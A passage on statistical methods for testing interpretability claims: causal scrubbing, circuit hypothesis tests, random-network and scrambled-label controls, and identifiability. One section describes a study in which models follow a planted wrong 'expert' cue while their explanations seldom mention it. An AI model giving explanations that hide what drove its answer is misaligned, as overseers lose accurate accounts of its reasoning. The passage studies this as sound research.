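Faithfulness tests check which components a circuit needs, but not what they compute. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) tests both. The researcher states which parts of the model matter and what each one represents. If this hypothesis is right, two activations that represent the same thing should be interchangeable, so the method swaps them and measures how much of the model's performance remains.

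Suppose a model reads three numbers and should answer "true" if the first or second is greater than 3. A researcher hypothesizes that component A checks the first number, B checks the second, D combines the two results, and C is irrelevant. On the input (5, 6, 7), she can replace A's activation with its activation on (8, 0, 4), because 5 and 8 are both greater than 3. She can replace C's activation with its activation on any input. The algorithm makes as many of these replacements at once as the hypothesis permits. If the hypothesis is right, the answers should stay the same.

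Now suppose she wrongly thinks that A checks whether the first number is odd. She could then run the model on (5, 0, 7) and give A its activation from (1, 6, 2), since 5 and 1 are both odd. A would signal that the first number is not greater than 3, and the model would wrongly answer "false". The test could not catch her mistake if the first number in her data were odd exactly when it was greater than 3.

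Redwood Research tried the method on a small model that detects whether parentheses are balanced. On a scale where 100% is the intact model and 0% is its performance with shuffled labels, two partial versions of the hypothesis scored 88% and 84%, and the full version scored 72%. The full version isn't necessarily worse, because its extra detail permits more swaps, which can lower the score. A hypothesis under which every detail of every input matters permits no swaps and scores 100%.

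The standard account of a two-layer model's induction heads scored 35%. The researchers raised the score to 86% by allowing information through extra pathways. An incomplete hypothesis can score too well if it omits components that work against the right answer, as some do in the indirect-object circuit. A few months later, one of the researchers admitted in a comment that they did not really know what these percentages meant. It is hard to judge whether a score of 72% is good without knowing what an ordinary wrong hypothesis would score.

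### Three strict tests on six circuits

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) turns the criteria for a good circuit into five hypothesis tests. Three compare a circuit with an ideal, and two compare it with random circuits.

The tests were applied to six published circuits. Two are synthetic circuits in models whose weights were compiled from short programs by a tool called Tracr, so the correct circuit is known. One reverses a sequence, and the other computes the proportion of tokens in a sequence that are "x". The other four are from trained models. Two of these are in very small models: the induction circuit, which continues repeated sequences, and the docstring circuit, which predicts the next variable name in a Python function's documentation. The indirect-object and greater-than circuits are in GPT-2 small. The greater-than circuit completes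 sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year.

A circuit here is a set of edges. Testing it requires replacing the information that edges outside the circuit would have carried. For most of the trained circuits, Shi and colleagues used activations from a corrupted prompt, such as the same sentence with 1901 in place of 1973. For induction, they used zeros.

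In the formulas below, C* is the candidate circuit, C̄* is the rest of the model, s is the score on a prompt x with correct answer y, and H₀ is the null hypothesis.

**Equivalence.** The null hypothesis is that the circuit and the model are about equally likely to beat each other on a random prompt:

H₀: |P(Δ > 0) − ½| < ε, where Δ = s(C*(x), y) − s(M(x), y).

With the paper's tolerance of ε = 0.1, the circuit should do better than the model on 40% to 60% of prompts. The test uses only the number of wins, as a sign test does, not their size.

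**Independence.** If the circuit does all the work, the rest of the model should know nothing about the task. The null hypothesis is that its scores are statistically independent of the full model's:

H₀: s(C̄*(X), Y) ⫫ s(M(X), Y).

The team used a permutation test on the dependence between the two lists of scores.

**Minimality.** For each edge e in the circuit, let δ(e, C) be the average absolute change in the score when e is removed. Some change is normal even for a useless edge, so the team built a comparison group. They added a random path to the circuit, removed one of the new edges, and recorded the change. They repeated this 10,000 times for the two GPT-2 circuits and 1,000 times for the others. The null hypothesis is that the edge being tested matters more than nearly all of these random additions:

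H₀: P(δ(e*, C*) > δ(eᴵ, Cᴵ)) > q*, with q* = 0.9.

Here e* is the edge being tested, Cᴵ is the circuit with a random path added, and eᴵ is an edge on that path. Rejecting H₀ means e* is unnecessary. To test m edges, the team used a Bonferroni-corrected threshold of 0.05/m.

In all three tests, the null hypothesis describes a good circuit, so a circuit passes if the test *fails* to reject the null. The caption of the paper's main results table states the opposite, but the text and appendices make the intended meaning clear.

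| Circuit | Prompts where the circuit beats the model | Equivalence | Independence (p) | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracr, reversal | not applicable | pass | pass (1.000) | pass |
| Tracr, proportion | not applicable | pass | pass (1.000) | pass |
| Induction | 3% | fail | pass (0.669) | pass |
| Docstring | 10% | fail | fail (0.01) | pass |
| Indirect object | 24% | fail | fail (0.01) | fail |
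| Greater-than | 7% | fail | fail (0.000) | fail |

Both synthetic circuits pass every test, but they pass equivalence by design, since they perform identically to their models and there were no wins or losses to count. Docstring's pass on minimality is doubtful because an appendix to the paper lists it as a failure, with fewer than half of its edges standing out from the random ones.

To see how much the failures of minimality matter, the team removed edges from each circuit, starting with those that had the least effect. They could remove about 20% of the edges from the indirect-object circuit and about 50% from the greater-than circuit with little loss of faithfulness.

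This result is compatible with Wang and colleagues' finding that every node in the indirect-object circuit mattered. They tested nodes, and counted a node as necessary if it mattered after they removed other nodes. Shi and colleagues tested edges by removing each one from an otherwise intact circuit. In the example with two identical circuits, removing any one edge changes nothing, so every edge would count as unnecessary under their test, even though a complete explanation must include both circuits.

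*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) distinguishes four other meanings of "minimal". In the weakest, the circuit contains at least one component whose removal breaks it. A stricter version requires this of every component, and a third requires it of every group of components. The strongest requires the circuit to have the smallest possible size. *Circuit Condensation* (2026), which retrains models so that each behaviour depends on fewer edges, produced 19 circuits small enough to check every subset of their edges. This took 5,952 tests for circuits of up to 13 edges, and the number of subsets doubles with each extra edge.

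### Why a pass can mean too little data

These three tests are easier to pass with a small sample, because they are less likely to detect a fault. The indirect-object circuit beat the model on 24% of prompts, far below the 40% that the equivalence test allows. At that rate, the circuit would pass the test with 25 prompts (6 wins, p = 0.07) but fail it with 50 (12 wins, p ≈ 0.01).

The minimality test has the same weakness. If one edge in a 50-edge circuit matters more than 88% of random additions, just short of the required 90%, the test would flag it about 15% of the time with 1,000 random additions and almost always with 10,000. The two circuits that failed were the ones tested with 10,000. Their failures still count, because many of their edges really were removable, but the other circuits' passes are less impressive.

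The induction circuit passed the independence test, but that result also deserves caution. Its measured dependence was 0.001, the same to three decimal places as for the indirect-object and docstring circuits, which failed. These values aren't strictly comparable across tasks, but noisy or limited data could explain the different results, and the induction dataset has only 40 sequences.

Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how often their equivalence and independence tests miss real faults. The equivalence testing described earlier for claims of no difference takes a large difference as its null hypothesis, so a circuit cannot pass just because there is too little data to detect its faults.

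Very large samples cause the opposite problem. A circuit that scores slightly lower than the model on every prompt has no wins, so it would fail the equivalence test even if the gap were too small to matter. The greater-than circuit failed all three strict tests but did best of the three circuits in uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso's worst-case evaluation. Even in its ten worst cases, its most likely answer matched the model's.

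### Comparison with random circuits

The other two tests use a *reference distribution* of random circuits and a null hypothesis that describes a bad circuit. To pass, a candidate has to beat enough random circuits to reject the null hypothesis.

**Sufficiency.** Let F(M, C) be the average squared difference between the scores of the model and the circuit, so that lower values mean greater faithfulness. The null hypothesis is that the candidate is more faithful than a random circuit Cʳ less than 90% of the time:

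H₀: P(F(M, C*) < F(M, Cʳ)) < q*, with q* = 0.9.

**Partial necessity.** The null hypothesis is that removing the candidate does more damage than removing a random circuit at most 90% of the time:

H₀: P(F(M, C̄*) > F(M, C̄ʳ)) ≤ q*.

Shi and colleagues drew 100 random circuits for each test, building each one by adding random paths from input to output until it reached a chosen size. A candidate must beat at least 96 of them to show, at α = 0.05, that its true winning rate is above 90%. If its true rate were exactly 90%, it would beat at least 95 about 5.8% of the time and at least 96 about 2.4% of the time.

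Comparing the candidate with a hundred circuits supports only a modest claim. If its true winning rate is 95%, it has only about a 44% chance of winning at least 96 of the comparisons. If it wins all 100, the result supports a winning rate of at least 97%, at the one-sided 95% level. The candidate could still fail to beat up to 3% of possible circuits, which is an astronomical number in a large model.

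The random circuits are the observations in this test, and each faithfulness score is an average over the same fixed set of prompts. The p-value therefore doesn't measure how much the result could vary with a different set of prompts, even if the test uses 10,000 random circuits.

In the sufficiency test, the docstring and induction circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits with 30% of the model's edges. The indirect-object and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful than even random circuits with 90%. The 90% result is less remarkable than it sounds, because a random circuit can contain most of a model and still miss something essential. If each edge had an independent 90% chance of inclusion, a random circuit would contain all 50 edges of a given set only about 0.5% of the time. The actual test samples whole paths rather than independent edges, so its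 figures differ.

Random circuits that contain the whole candidate should be about as faithful as the candidate itself. The team therefore advises against requiring the candidate to beat a larger share of random circuits than the share that omit part of it. If 15% of random circuits contain the whole candidate, the test should require it to beat at most 85% of all random circuits.

### Which random circuits to use

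All four trained circuits passed the partial necessity test against random circuits of the same size drawn from outside the candidate circuit. This is an easy comparison because the random circuits can't contain any of the candidate's edges. Passing it shows that the candidate's edges matter more than the edges the researcher left out. The docstring circuit no longer passed when the random circuits could include edges from anywhere in the model.

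In the tests with larger random circuits, even removing the entire model did less damage than removing the candidate circuit on the indirect-object and greater-than tasks. This happened only when the team replaced the removed activations with activations from corrupted prompts, not when they used zeros. With corrupted prompts, replacing every activation just runs the model normally on another prompt, while replacing some of them mixes activations from two prompts. The team concludes that the damage from removing a circuit isn't enough by itself to establish the circuit's quality.

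*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) lists six choices involved in an ablation, including the replacement value. The seven earlier studies it compares each made a different combination of these choices. A p-value from comparing a proposed circuit with random circuits therefore applies only to the chosen ablation method.

Random heads should match the selected heads in layer as well as number, because removing heads from an early layer can damage almost anything the model does. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) matched on both and drew ten random sets for each test. On one task, ablating the selected heads in the model OLMo lowered accuracy by 80.5 percentage points. Ablating the matched random sets lowered it by 57.5 points on average, so most of the damage didn't depend on choosing those particular heads.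 On the same task in Pythia, ablating the selected heads lowered accuracy by 38 points, while the random sets ranged from a loss of 73 points to a gain of 1.

Ten random sets are also too few for a rank-based test to reach significance at the conventional 0.05 level. Even if the selected heads do more damage than all ten, the one-sided p-value is 1/11, or about 0.09.

A single random set can be badly misleading. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) first used one matched random set per condition. For Pythia 1B, ablating that set raised the measured score from 4% to 36%, but eight further sets gave an average of 8% and a maximum of 28%. For OLMo 1B, the original random set was typical. The extra sets were needed to tell these cases apart. *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering* (2025) reports that with a randomly extracted circuit, the probability of the right answer fell to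 between 0.045 and 0.081 in three models. This is a useful check, but readers also need the spread across random circuits to judge it.

Random circuits also provide a baseline for faithfulness scores. In *Query Circuits* (2025), random circuits scored about 0.1 to 0.2 for faithfulness on two sets of exam questions, so a score of 0.2 there is no evidence of a mechanism. An empty circuit is another useful baseline. *ApproxBrain* (2026) searched for circuits in simulated nervous systems and found that in one nerve cord, the input and output connections alone reproduced most of the response, so almost any circuit would have looked sufficient.

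A claim that two circuits overlap requires yet another comparison. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) compared the ten most important attention heads in a dense model with the ten most important in a 75%-sparse version. On one set of prompts, the average overlap (heads in both lists divided by heads in either) was 0.666, or about eight shared heads out of ten. Two lists of ten drawn uniformly at random from 144 heads, the number in GPT-2 small, would share fewer than one head on average.

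Some heads score highly in both versions, so they are likely to appear in both lists anyway. In the paper, random lists drawn in proportion to the heads' scores overlapped about as much as the observed lists. The overlap therefore gives little evidence of shared structure beyond what the scores already imply.

### Including the search in the test

Researchers usually find a circuit by searching for components that affect performance on a task. Random circuits are not selected this way, so the comparison with them should use prompts that were not used in the search, as should a test of any hand-picked example.

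Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, note that the tests by Shi and colleagues treat the circuit as fixed. They study how much the circuit would change with different data. In their account, each component has a true average importance across all relevant prompts. The researcher estimates this importance from a sample and keeps the components that score above a cut-off. Small errors in the estimates can push many components across the cut-off.

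To measure how stable the discovered circuits were, researchers created 100 datasets by resampling the original prompts with replacement, then repeated the whole search on each. They did this for three tasks and three models, including GPT-2 small. The resulting circuits were highly unstable, and the effects of individual edges varied widely between prompts even when calculated exactly. A significance test can be valid for one of these circuits without giving any reason to expect another search to find the same circuit.

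Some searches are more stable. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) looked for circuits that distinguish living from non-living things in four models. Searches on three different sets of prompts found circuits whose overlap ranged from 0.8 to 1.0. At the size where each circuit first reached 85% faithfulness, it scored 86 to 94 percentage points higher than circuits of random edges. Three searches are far fewer than 100, but they are enough to show that circuit searches can give stable results.

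None of the five tests by Shi and colleagues checks what the circuit's parts do, so a stable and faithful circuit could pass them all even if the researcher had misinterpreted every head. *Circuit Condensation* tests the interpretation more directly on the indirect-object task. It swaps the information that, according to Wang and colleagues, the heads for suppressing the repeated name should carry, then checks whether the model's answer flips as predicted. The answer flipped in 64.5% of cases in the unmodified model and 93% in a retrained one. Swapping a random set of the same size worked 3% of the time, and a deliberately false hypothesis about the heads never worked.

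## Controls that lack the mechanism or the variable

A comparison with random circuits helps show which parts of a trained network matter for a task, but not whether the method would also give a positive result where no mechanism exists. To test that, a researcher can run the whole analysis on a system known to lack the mechanism, or keep the trained network and remove only the property she claims to have found.

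### The dead salmon

In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) put a dead salmon in a brain scanner. They showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked what emotion the people were feeling. They then compared the signal during the photographs with the signal during rest, separately for each of 8,064 voxels, the small blocks that make up the image.

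In 16 voxels, the difference had a p-value below 0.001, and several of these voxels formed a cluster inside the salmon's brain cavity. With no real effect, about 8 of the 8,064 voxels should pass that threshold by chance. Sixteen is not very surprising, because the team had smoothed the images, so neighbouring voxels tended to pass or fail together.

The team then tried two corrections for multiple comparisons. One limits the *family-wise error rate*, the probability of at least one false positive across all the tests, as the Bonferroni correction does. The other limits the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of false positives among the results that pass. No voxel was significant under either correction, even when the team relaxed the limit from 5% to 25%.

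All the major software packages for brain imaging already offered corrections for multiple comparisons. In the journal version of the salmon study, Bennett and colleagues reported that 193 of 260 relevant 2008 studies in *NeuroImage* (74%) used them, but only 9 of 42 researchers at one conference poster session did. Many researchers relied instead on a strict threshold and a minimum cluster size. The uncorrected salmon analysis used both (p < 0.001 and at least three voxels) and still produced a cluster.

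A dead salmon makes a good test case because we know it cannot respond to photographs. Any apparent response is therefore a false positive, however small its p-value.

### Sentiment in an untrained network

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes the same kind of test on BERT. The researchers gave the model random weights, so it had learned nothing about language. They ran it on 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews, averaged the activations over each sentence, and looked in those averages for signs of whether the review was positive or negative.

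The researchers first reduced each layer's activations to principal components, the directions along which the sentences vary most, and correlated each component with the sentiment label. Several correlations had p < 0.05. To imitate the salmon study, they left out a correction for multiple comparisons, and they don't expect the correlations to remain significant with one.

Simple probes trained on each layer also predicted the sentiment of held-out sentences better than chance. This is a harder problem because the probes are reliably accurate, so the result would remain after a correction for multiple comparisons. A random network still turns each word into its own pattern of numbers, so a sentence containing "awful" produces different activations from one containing "wonderful", and a probe can learn which patterns go with bad reviews. The probe's accuracy therefore does not show that the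 network works out the sentiment of what it reads.

The paper uses "dead salmon" for any case in which a full analysis finds an explanation in a system known to lack the relevant mechanism. It cites earlier examples for most of the field's methods, including probes, circuit searches and saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that affected the output.

### Testing against randomised networks

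The remedy that the paper proposes is to use random networks, not guessing, as the reference distribution:

1. Choose a score T for the finding, such as a probe's accuracy on held-out sentences, and compute it for the trained network. Call the result T_obs.
2. Make B copies of the network with the same architecture and fresh random weights.
3. Run the same method on every copy, including any search for the best layer, and record each copy's score.
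4. Count the copies that score at least as well as the trained network, and compute

p = (1 + number of copies with T ≥ T_obs) / (B + 1).

With B = 99, the smallest possible p-value is 1/100, or 0.01, which occurs when the trained network beats every copy. If four copies match or beat it, p is 0.05. Adding 1 to the numerator and denominator counts the trained network as one of the B + 1 networks, as in a permutation test with random shuffles. The test keeps its false-positive rate for any B, and 19 copies are enough to reach 0.05.

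The researchers tried this with 100 random copies on three probing tasks. On film reviews, this time with 1,000 sentences, probes on every layer of the trained BERT beat guessing by a wide margin, but none did significantly better than probes on the random copies. The probes' success is therefore not evidence that BERT learned anything about sentiment. The result doesn't rule out such learning either, because the gap between the trained model and the copies grew in the later layers.

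The second task was to identify parts of speech. Only BERT's middle layers beat the random copies, and by a much smaller margin than they beat a baseline that always guesses the most common label.

For the third task, the researchers probed Pythia-160M's activations on place names for the places' latitude and longitude. They randomised the layers but kept the trained *embeddings*, the vectors that represent each token before the first layer. A probe on the embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in the coordinates (an R² of about 0.45). After the random layers, R² fell to about 0.38. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and by the last layers the gap was about 25 standard deviations.

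That gap is overwhelming evidence that training the layers made a difference, but the difference may be small. If random networks' scores vary little, even a slight improvement can be many standard deviations above their mean.

The paper calls the test a low bar. The null hypothesis is that the trained network's score is typical of a random network. Rejecting it shows that training improved the score, but a researcher's account of what the network learned could still be wrong.

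### Breaking only part of the network

The third probing task kept the trained embeddings because the question was what the later layers add. With random embeddings as well, the test could not have separated the two. Other controls destroy other parts of what the network learned:

| What the researcher changes | What stays the same | What it suggests if the control scores just as well |
|---|---|---|
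| All the weights | Architecture and input text | The result may not depend on training |
| Every layer after the embeddings | Trained embeddings | The result may come from the embeddings |
| One block of layers | The rest of the trained network | The result may not depend on what that block learned |
| The weights, to those from earlier in training | Whatever the network had learned by then | The result may not depend on later training |
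| The activations, by a random rotation | Distances and angles between activations | The result may not depend on individual neurons |
| The labels, by shuffling | The trained network and the text | The score may have nothing to do with the property |

The right control depends on the claim. Trott found that heads attending to the previous token usually emerge around training step 1,000, so a checkpoint from well before that step would be a natural control for a claim about what such heads do. A random rotation would be a poor control for an ordinary linear probe, because the researcher retrains the probe after the rotation, and it can learn the rotated direction and do just as well. The same rotation would be a good control for the claim that single neurons have clear meanings, because it mixes the neurons together.

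*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* adds that most of these controls need little compute, even for large models. They don't require retraining the network, and several take one forward pass or less.

### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Bricken and colleagues found most features from a shuffled copy of their one-layer model hard to interpret, which is the result a good method should give. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar check on deeper models, in which trained and random networks differed much less.

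They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and compared each trained model with three random versions. The first was the published model before any training. The second replaced every weight matrix with random numbers of the same mean and variance, and the third did the same but kept the trained embeddings. They also included a control that should fail, which was the trained model with a token's embedding replaced by fresh random noise each time the token appeared.

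They then trained sparse autoencoders on 100 million tokens of text and sampled 100 features from each autoencoder. Llama 3.1 70B wrote an explanation of each feature. It was then given passages with certain tokens marked and used the explanation to predict whether the feature was active on those tokens. This procedure, called *automated interpretability*, is common because tens of thousands of features are too many to interpret by hand.

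In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise control scored close to chance. In the smallest models, the random versions did relatively poorly, which fits the earlier one-layer result. The random versions were also closer to the trained model than to the noise control on measures of how well the autoencoder rebuilt the activations.

The features themselves were quite different. One feature from the random versions of the largest model was active on the word "trainers", most strongly in texts about tennis coaches, training equipment and Asics shoes. Another was active on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". These features detect a token regardless of what it means. They can score highly because an explanation that names the token predicts their activations very well.

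Heap and colleagues measured this by calculating how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. The spread grew in later layers of the trained models but stayed low in the random ones. The random models' features also became harder to explain as they covered more tokens, whereas some of the trained model's features covered many tokens and still fitted their explanations. An average over 100 features hides this difference.

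The researchers conclude that a high average score is not enough to show that sparse autoencoders find real features in trained models. They do not conclude that the autoencoders fail to find them. They recommend random baselines and better measures of how abstract a feature is. They tested only one family of models, and they repeated the analysis with several random seeds only for the smallest model. Still, the overlap is a serious problem for any paper whose main evidence is an average interpretability score. It is a much smaller problem for the Arabic-script feature, which responds to many different tokens and affects the model's predictions.

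### Structure that comes from the input

The photographs shown to the dead salmon had no effect on its brain, so there was no true signal to find. A random network, however, processes its input and can preserve real structure from it, so a method that reports this structure is correct.

Heap and colleagues show with a simple calculation how this can happen. Suppose that an activation vector x is a mixture of a few active features, so that x = Dz + noise, where z is a list of feature strengths that are mostly zero and the columns of D are the features' directions. If a random weight matrix W multiplies x, the result is

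Wx = (WD)z + W × noise.

Multiplying x by W changes the directions of the features but not their strengths z, so an autoencoder that could find the features in x may well find them in Wx too. Language has a lot of this sparse structure, since most words are absent from most sentences.

Real networks also contain nonlinear steps, which can add sparse structure of their own. When Heap and colleagues fed random noise through a small random network, the outputs looked almost as sparse as those from structured data. So some of what an autoencoder finds in a random transformer may come from the text and some from the architecture, and the paper leaves open which matters more. How much trained and random networks differ may also depend on the data. An earlier study they cite, of models trained on chess games, found that autoencoders extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained networks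 than from random ones. One possible reason is that a useful idea in chess, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, doesn't have its own token.

A positive result in a random network is therefore a problem for only some claims. If a probe can read parts of speech from a layer of the trained BERT, that remains true even if a probe can also read them from a random one. But the claim that BERT learned to represent parts of speech in that layer requires the probe to do better on the trained network than on the random one.

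### Removing the variable and keeping the model

Randomizing the weights changes at once everything the network learned. When a claim is about one variable, a more precise control keeps the trained model and the procedure and removes only that variable. In *What Would Falsify It?*, released in September 2026, Arshia Eftekharizadeh uses such controls to study whether a model's explanation of an answer it has just given depends on what caused the answer or only on the answer itself.

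The cause is known in this experiment because the researcher supplies it. Each of 2,116 multiple-choice questions comes with the sentence "A domain expert reviewing this question concluded that the answer is (X)", where X is always wrong. This cue raised the rate of answering X by 68 percentage points in Qwen3-1.7B, 64 in Llama-3.2-3B and 65 in Qwen3-8B. The models' explanations mentioned the expert 1.8%, 0.4% and 6.4% of the time, respectively. An explanation that doesn't mention the cue could still depend on it, so Eftekharizadeh looked for signs of this dependence in the activations.

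The first test was whether a few components carried most of the cue's effect on the explanation. On one set of questions, the top components had 2.4 times the effect of random components of the same type from the same layers. On a separate set, the ratio was 1.85, below the study's required 2.0.

The second test copied activations from the run that produced the answer into the run that produced the explanation. This shifted the prediction for the explanation's first word by 0.194 on the study's scale. Activations from a run in which the expert named a different wrong option shifted it by 0.189, so nearly all of the effect came from inserting another run's activations, whichever option the cue had named. Without this control, the 0.194 shift would have looked like good evidence that the cue's identity carried over.

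### A direction fitted to scrambled labels

The third test is the most instructive because its first results looked best. For each question, Eftekharizadeh recorded one activation with the cue naming X and another with the cue naming a different wrong option, X′. Subtracting one activation from the other removes whatever the question itself contributes. A least-squares fit to many such differences estimates one vector for each option letter. The direction from X to X′ is the difference between the two letters' vectors, scaled to length 1.

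In Llama-3.2-3B, these vectors predicted the differences on held-out questions with an R² of 0.95, so the model's activations clearly encode which option the expert named. To test whether the explanation depends on this information, Eftekharizadeh erased the part of the activation along the direction and measured how far the prediction for the explanation's first word moved towards what it would have been if the cue had named X′. A score of 1 equals the effect of changing the cue itself.

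The effect was 0.0028, with a 95% interval from 0.0022 to 0.0035. That is only 0.28% of the effect of changing the cue, but it is clearly above zero. Eftekharizadeh compared it with two controls:

- A *geometry-matched* control is a random direction drawn to have the same typical spread as the model's activations. It tests whether erasing any ordinary direction would do the same.
- A *scrambled-label* control comes from the same fit to the same activations, but with the option letters randomly reassigned for each question. It tests whether the fitting procedure would produce the effect without knowing which letter was which.

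The real direction had a larger effect than the geometry-matched one in all three repetitions, but the scrambled direction reproduced 61% to 76% of the real direction's effect. A rule fixed before the final data required this share to be reliably below 50%. Edit size doesn't explain the difference between the real and scrambled directions, since erasing either one changed the activations by about the same amount. With only the geometry-matched control, the study would have reported a specific effect of the cue.

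Eftekharizadeh points out that the scrambled control changes which letters are paired with which, as well as the labels. Scrambling also leaves the activation differences unchanged, so the scrambled direction is still a weighted sum of real differences between one cue and another. Erasing it could therefore remove some information about the cue. If so, part of the 61% to 76% is a real effect of the cue, and the control is stricter than it needs to be.

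For this reason, among others, the failed control doesn't show that Llama's explanations ignore the cue. Eftekharizadeh concludes only that this evidence doesn't establish that they use it. The explanations could depend on the cue through another layer, several positions at once, or a representation that no single direction captures. The direction had even less effect in the two Qwen models. It had no detectable effect in the smaller one, and in the larger one its best effect was about a hundredth of a percent of the effect of changing the cue.

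### A pass with a confound

Eftekharizadeh later tested a fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, under the same rules. Erasing the direction had no clear effect in the final data, although it had seemed to in an earlier set of questions used to check the design. A second intervention replaced the activation's component along the direction with its value under the other cue. Its effect was 0.00047, with an interval from 0.00020 to 0.00075, and it exceeded both controls by the margin required to pass in every repetition.

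The pass is weaker evidence than it sounds because the edits differed in size. All the directions had length 1, but the size of an edit depends on how much the activation changes along its direction. The real direction changed the activations about 3 times as much as the scrambled one and about 12 times as much as the geometry-matched one. A larger edit can be expected to have a larger effect, whatever its direction represents. Eftekharizadeh reports both the pass and the imbalance, and did not change the rule or rescale the edits afterwards.

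The design has another confound that affects all four models. The model always has to explain answer X, so changing the cue from X to X′ changes both which option the expert names and whether the expert agrees with the answer. An effect could come from either change. A researcher could separate them by comparing two cues that name different options but both disagree with the answer.

The fourth model is also a good reason not to treat a high R² as evidence of use. The cue moved its answers about 30% of the time, compared with 64% for Llama-3.2-3B, but the R² was nearly the same, at 0.94 against 0.95.

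### Choosing a control for an existence claim

For an existence proof, the control must be able to produce the same evidence without the claimed content. An untrained copy of Claude 3.5 Haiku would never answer "Sacramento", so its failure would not show whether the trained model uses Texas as an intermediate step to reach "Austin". A better control would be to inject equally strong features for something other than California into the trained model and count how often it still answers "Sacramento".

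The geometry-matched direction has the same fault, though it is less obvious. Most directions in a model's activations have little to do with option letters, so a direction fitted to differences between option letters should outperform them easily, even if the fit has the letters wrong. The scrambled direction is a stricter control because it comes from the same data and procedure. Heap and colleagues' noise control was similarly easy to outperform, since even the random networks did so.

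Different parts of one claim can need different controls. To test whether training produced the Arabic-script feature, a researcher can look for a similar feature in a random network. That feature would have to respond to many Arabic tokens, because a random network is likely to contain features for single characters anyway. To test whether the model uses the feature, she needs the trained network, because a random network's predictions are already useless. The right control is to remove other features that are also active on Arabic text, with edits of the same size, and check whether the model's predictions of Arabic worsen as much.

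## Rival explanations and the effect of analytic choices

Two researchers can explain the same finding by different mechanisms even when it is statistically significant, beats its controls and holds up on fresh prompts. A significance test compares an explanation with a null hypothesis, not with other explanations that would have produced the same data. More data of the same kind won't show which explanation is right.

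An explanation is *identifiable* if it is the only one in the class considered that fits the available evidence. The term comes from statistics, where a model is identifiable if different parameter values always predict different data. For example, a researcher who can observe only the sum of two numbers may learn that they add up to 5, but she can't determine whether they are 2 and 3 or 1 and 4, however many measurements she takes.

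### Two pathways to one output

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a small example. A system receives an input X, which is 0 or 1. Two internal nodes, A and B, each copy X. The output Y is 1 if A or B is 1, so Y always equals X.

To test a candidate circuit, the researcher sets every node outside it to 0 and checks the output:

| Circuit | Output when X = 0 | Output when X = 1 | Matches the system |
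|---|---|---|---|
| Neither node | 0 | 0 | no |
| A only | 0 | 1 | yes |
| B only | 0 | 1 | yes |
| A and B | 0 | 1 | yes |

Three circuits are perfectly faithful. Choosing the smallest still leaves two, and because A and B are interchangeable, no rule that treats them alike can choose between these two circuits. Ablating one node at a time doesn't help either, because removing only A or only B changes nothing, as with the two identical circuits described earlier.

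The researcher can tell these circuits apart by setting A and B to 1 separately while X is 0. Setting A to 1 makes the system output 1, but the circuit with only B predicts 0 because it doesn't include A. Setting B to 1 rules out the circuit with only A in the same way, which leaves the circuit with both nodes. Setting A to 1 amounts to patching in its activation from a run where X was 1, so activation patching can separate explanations that ablation cannot. The direction of the patch matters, because patching A from a run with X = 0 into a run with X = 1 doesn't change the output, which B keeps at 1.

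The paper calls this *overdetermination*, where several causes are each sufficient for the same result. It contrasts this with *underspecification*, where the data are too limited to choose between models, as when many different probes fit the same activations equally well. Restricting the class of explanations helps with underspecification, while overdetermination requires more varied interventions. The right intervention was easy to find here because the pathways were known in advance. In a large network, a backup pathway may operate only in some contexts, and nobody knows beforehand which interventions will reveal it.

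### Every circuit in a small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for rival explanations in networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example is a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three units each, and one output. They trained it to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1.

The researchers first ran every possible circuit in the network on its own and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to interpret each circuit's units as logic gates. One unit can have several interpretations. Suppose its activation is 0.1 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when one of them is 1 and 0.9 when both are. With a cut-off of 0.3 the unit is an OR gate, and with a cut-off of 0.7 it is an AND gate. The 85 circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, or 45,543 in total. A diagram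 in the paper gives 25 "unique abstractions" for the same network without explaining the difference, so the exact total should be treated with some caution, but both counts are well above one.

The researchers also searched in the other direction, from algorithm to network. One algorithm for XOR checks that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs are not both 1, while another checks separately for "A but not B" and "B but not A". For each algorithm, they looked for groups of units whose activations matched its intermediate steps. They scored each match by *interchange intervention accuracy*, the share of activation swaps after which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts. They found 159 matches with a perfect score, including some for each algorithm.

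They then trained many networks with between two and five units in each hidden layer. The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 in the smallest networks to 910,000 in the largest, and the median number of perfect matches to an algorithm rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one perfect match. The circuit counts are lower bounds, because the search covered only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network.

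Still, the 910,000 interpretations may not all be seriously different theories. Some circuits may differ only by a connection that does nothing. The researchers also required only that a circuit reproduce the output, so Wang and colleagues' completeness test would probably reject many of the circuits that leave out a redundant route. The task also has only four possible inputs, apart from some added noise, so an explanation has few chances to fail. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four gates.

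The researchers also tested a larger network, with 784 inputs, that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. They could search only its last few layers exhaustively, and found 3,209 valid circuits there. Any valid circuit in the earlier layers could continue into each of these, so the whole network has either no valid circuit or at least 3,209. Large language models may be different, but they argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale has to show why.

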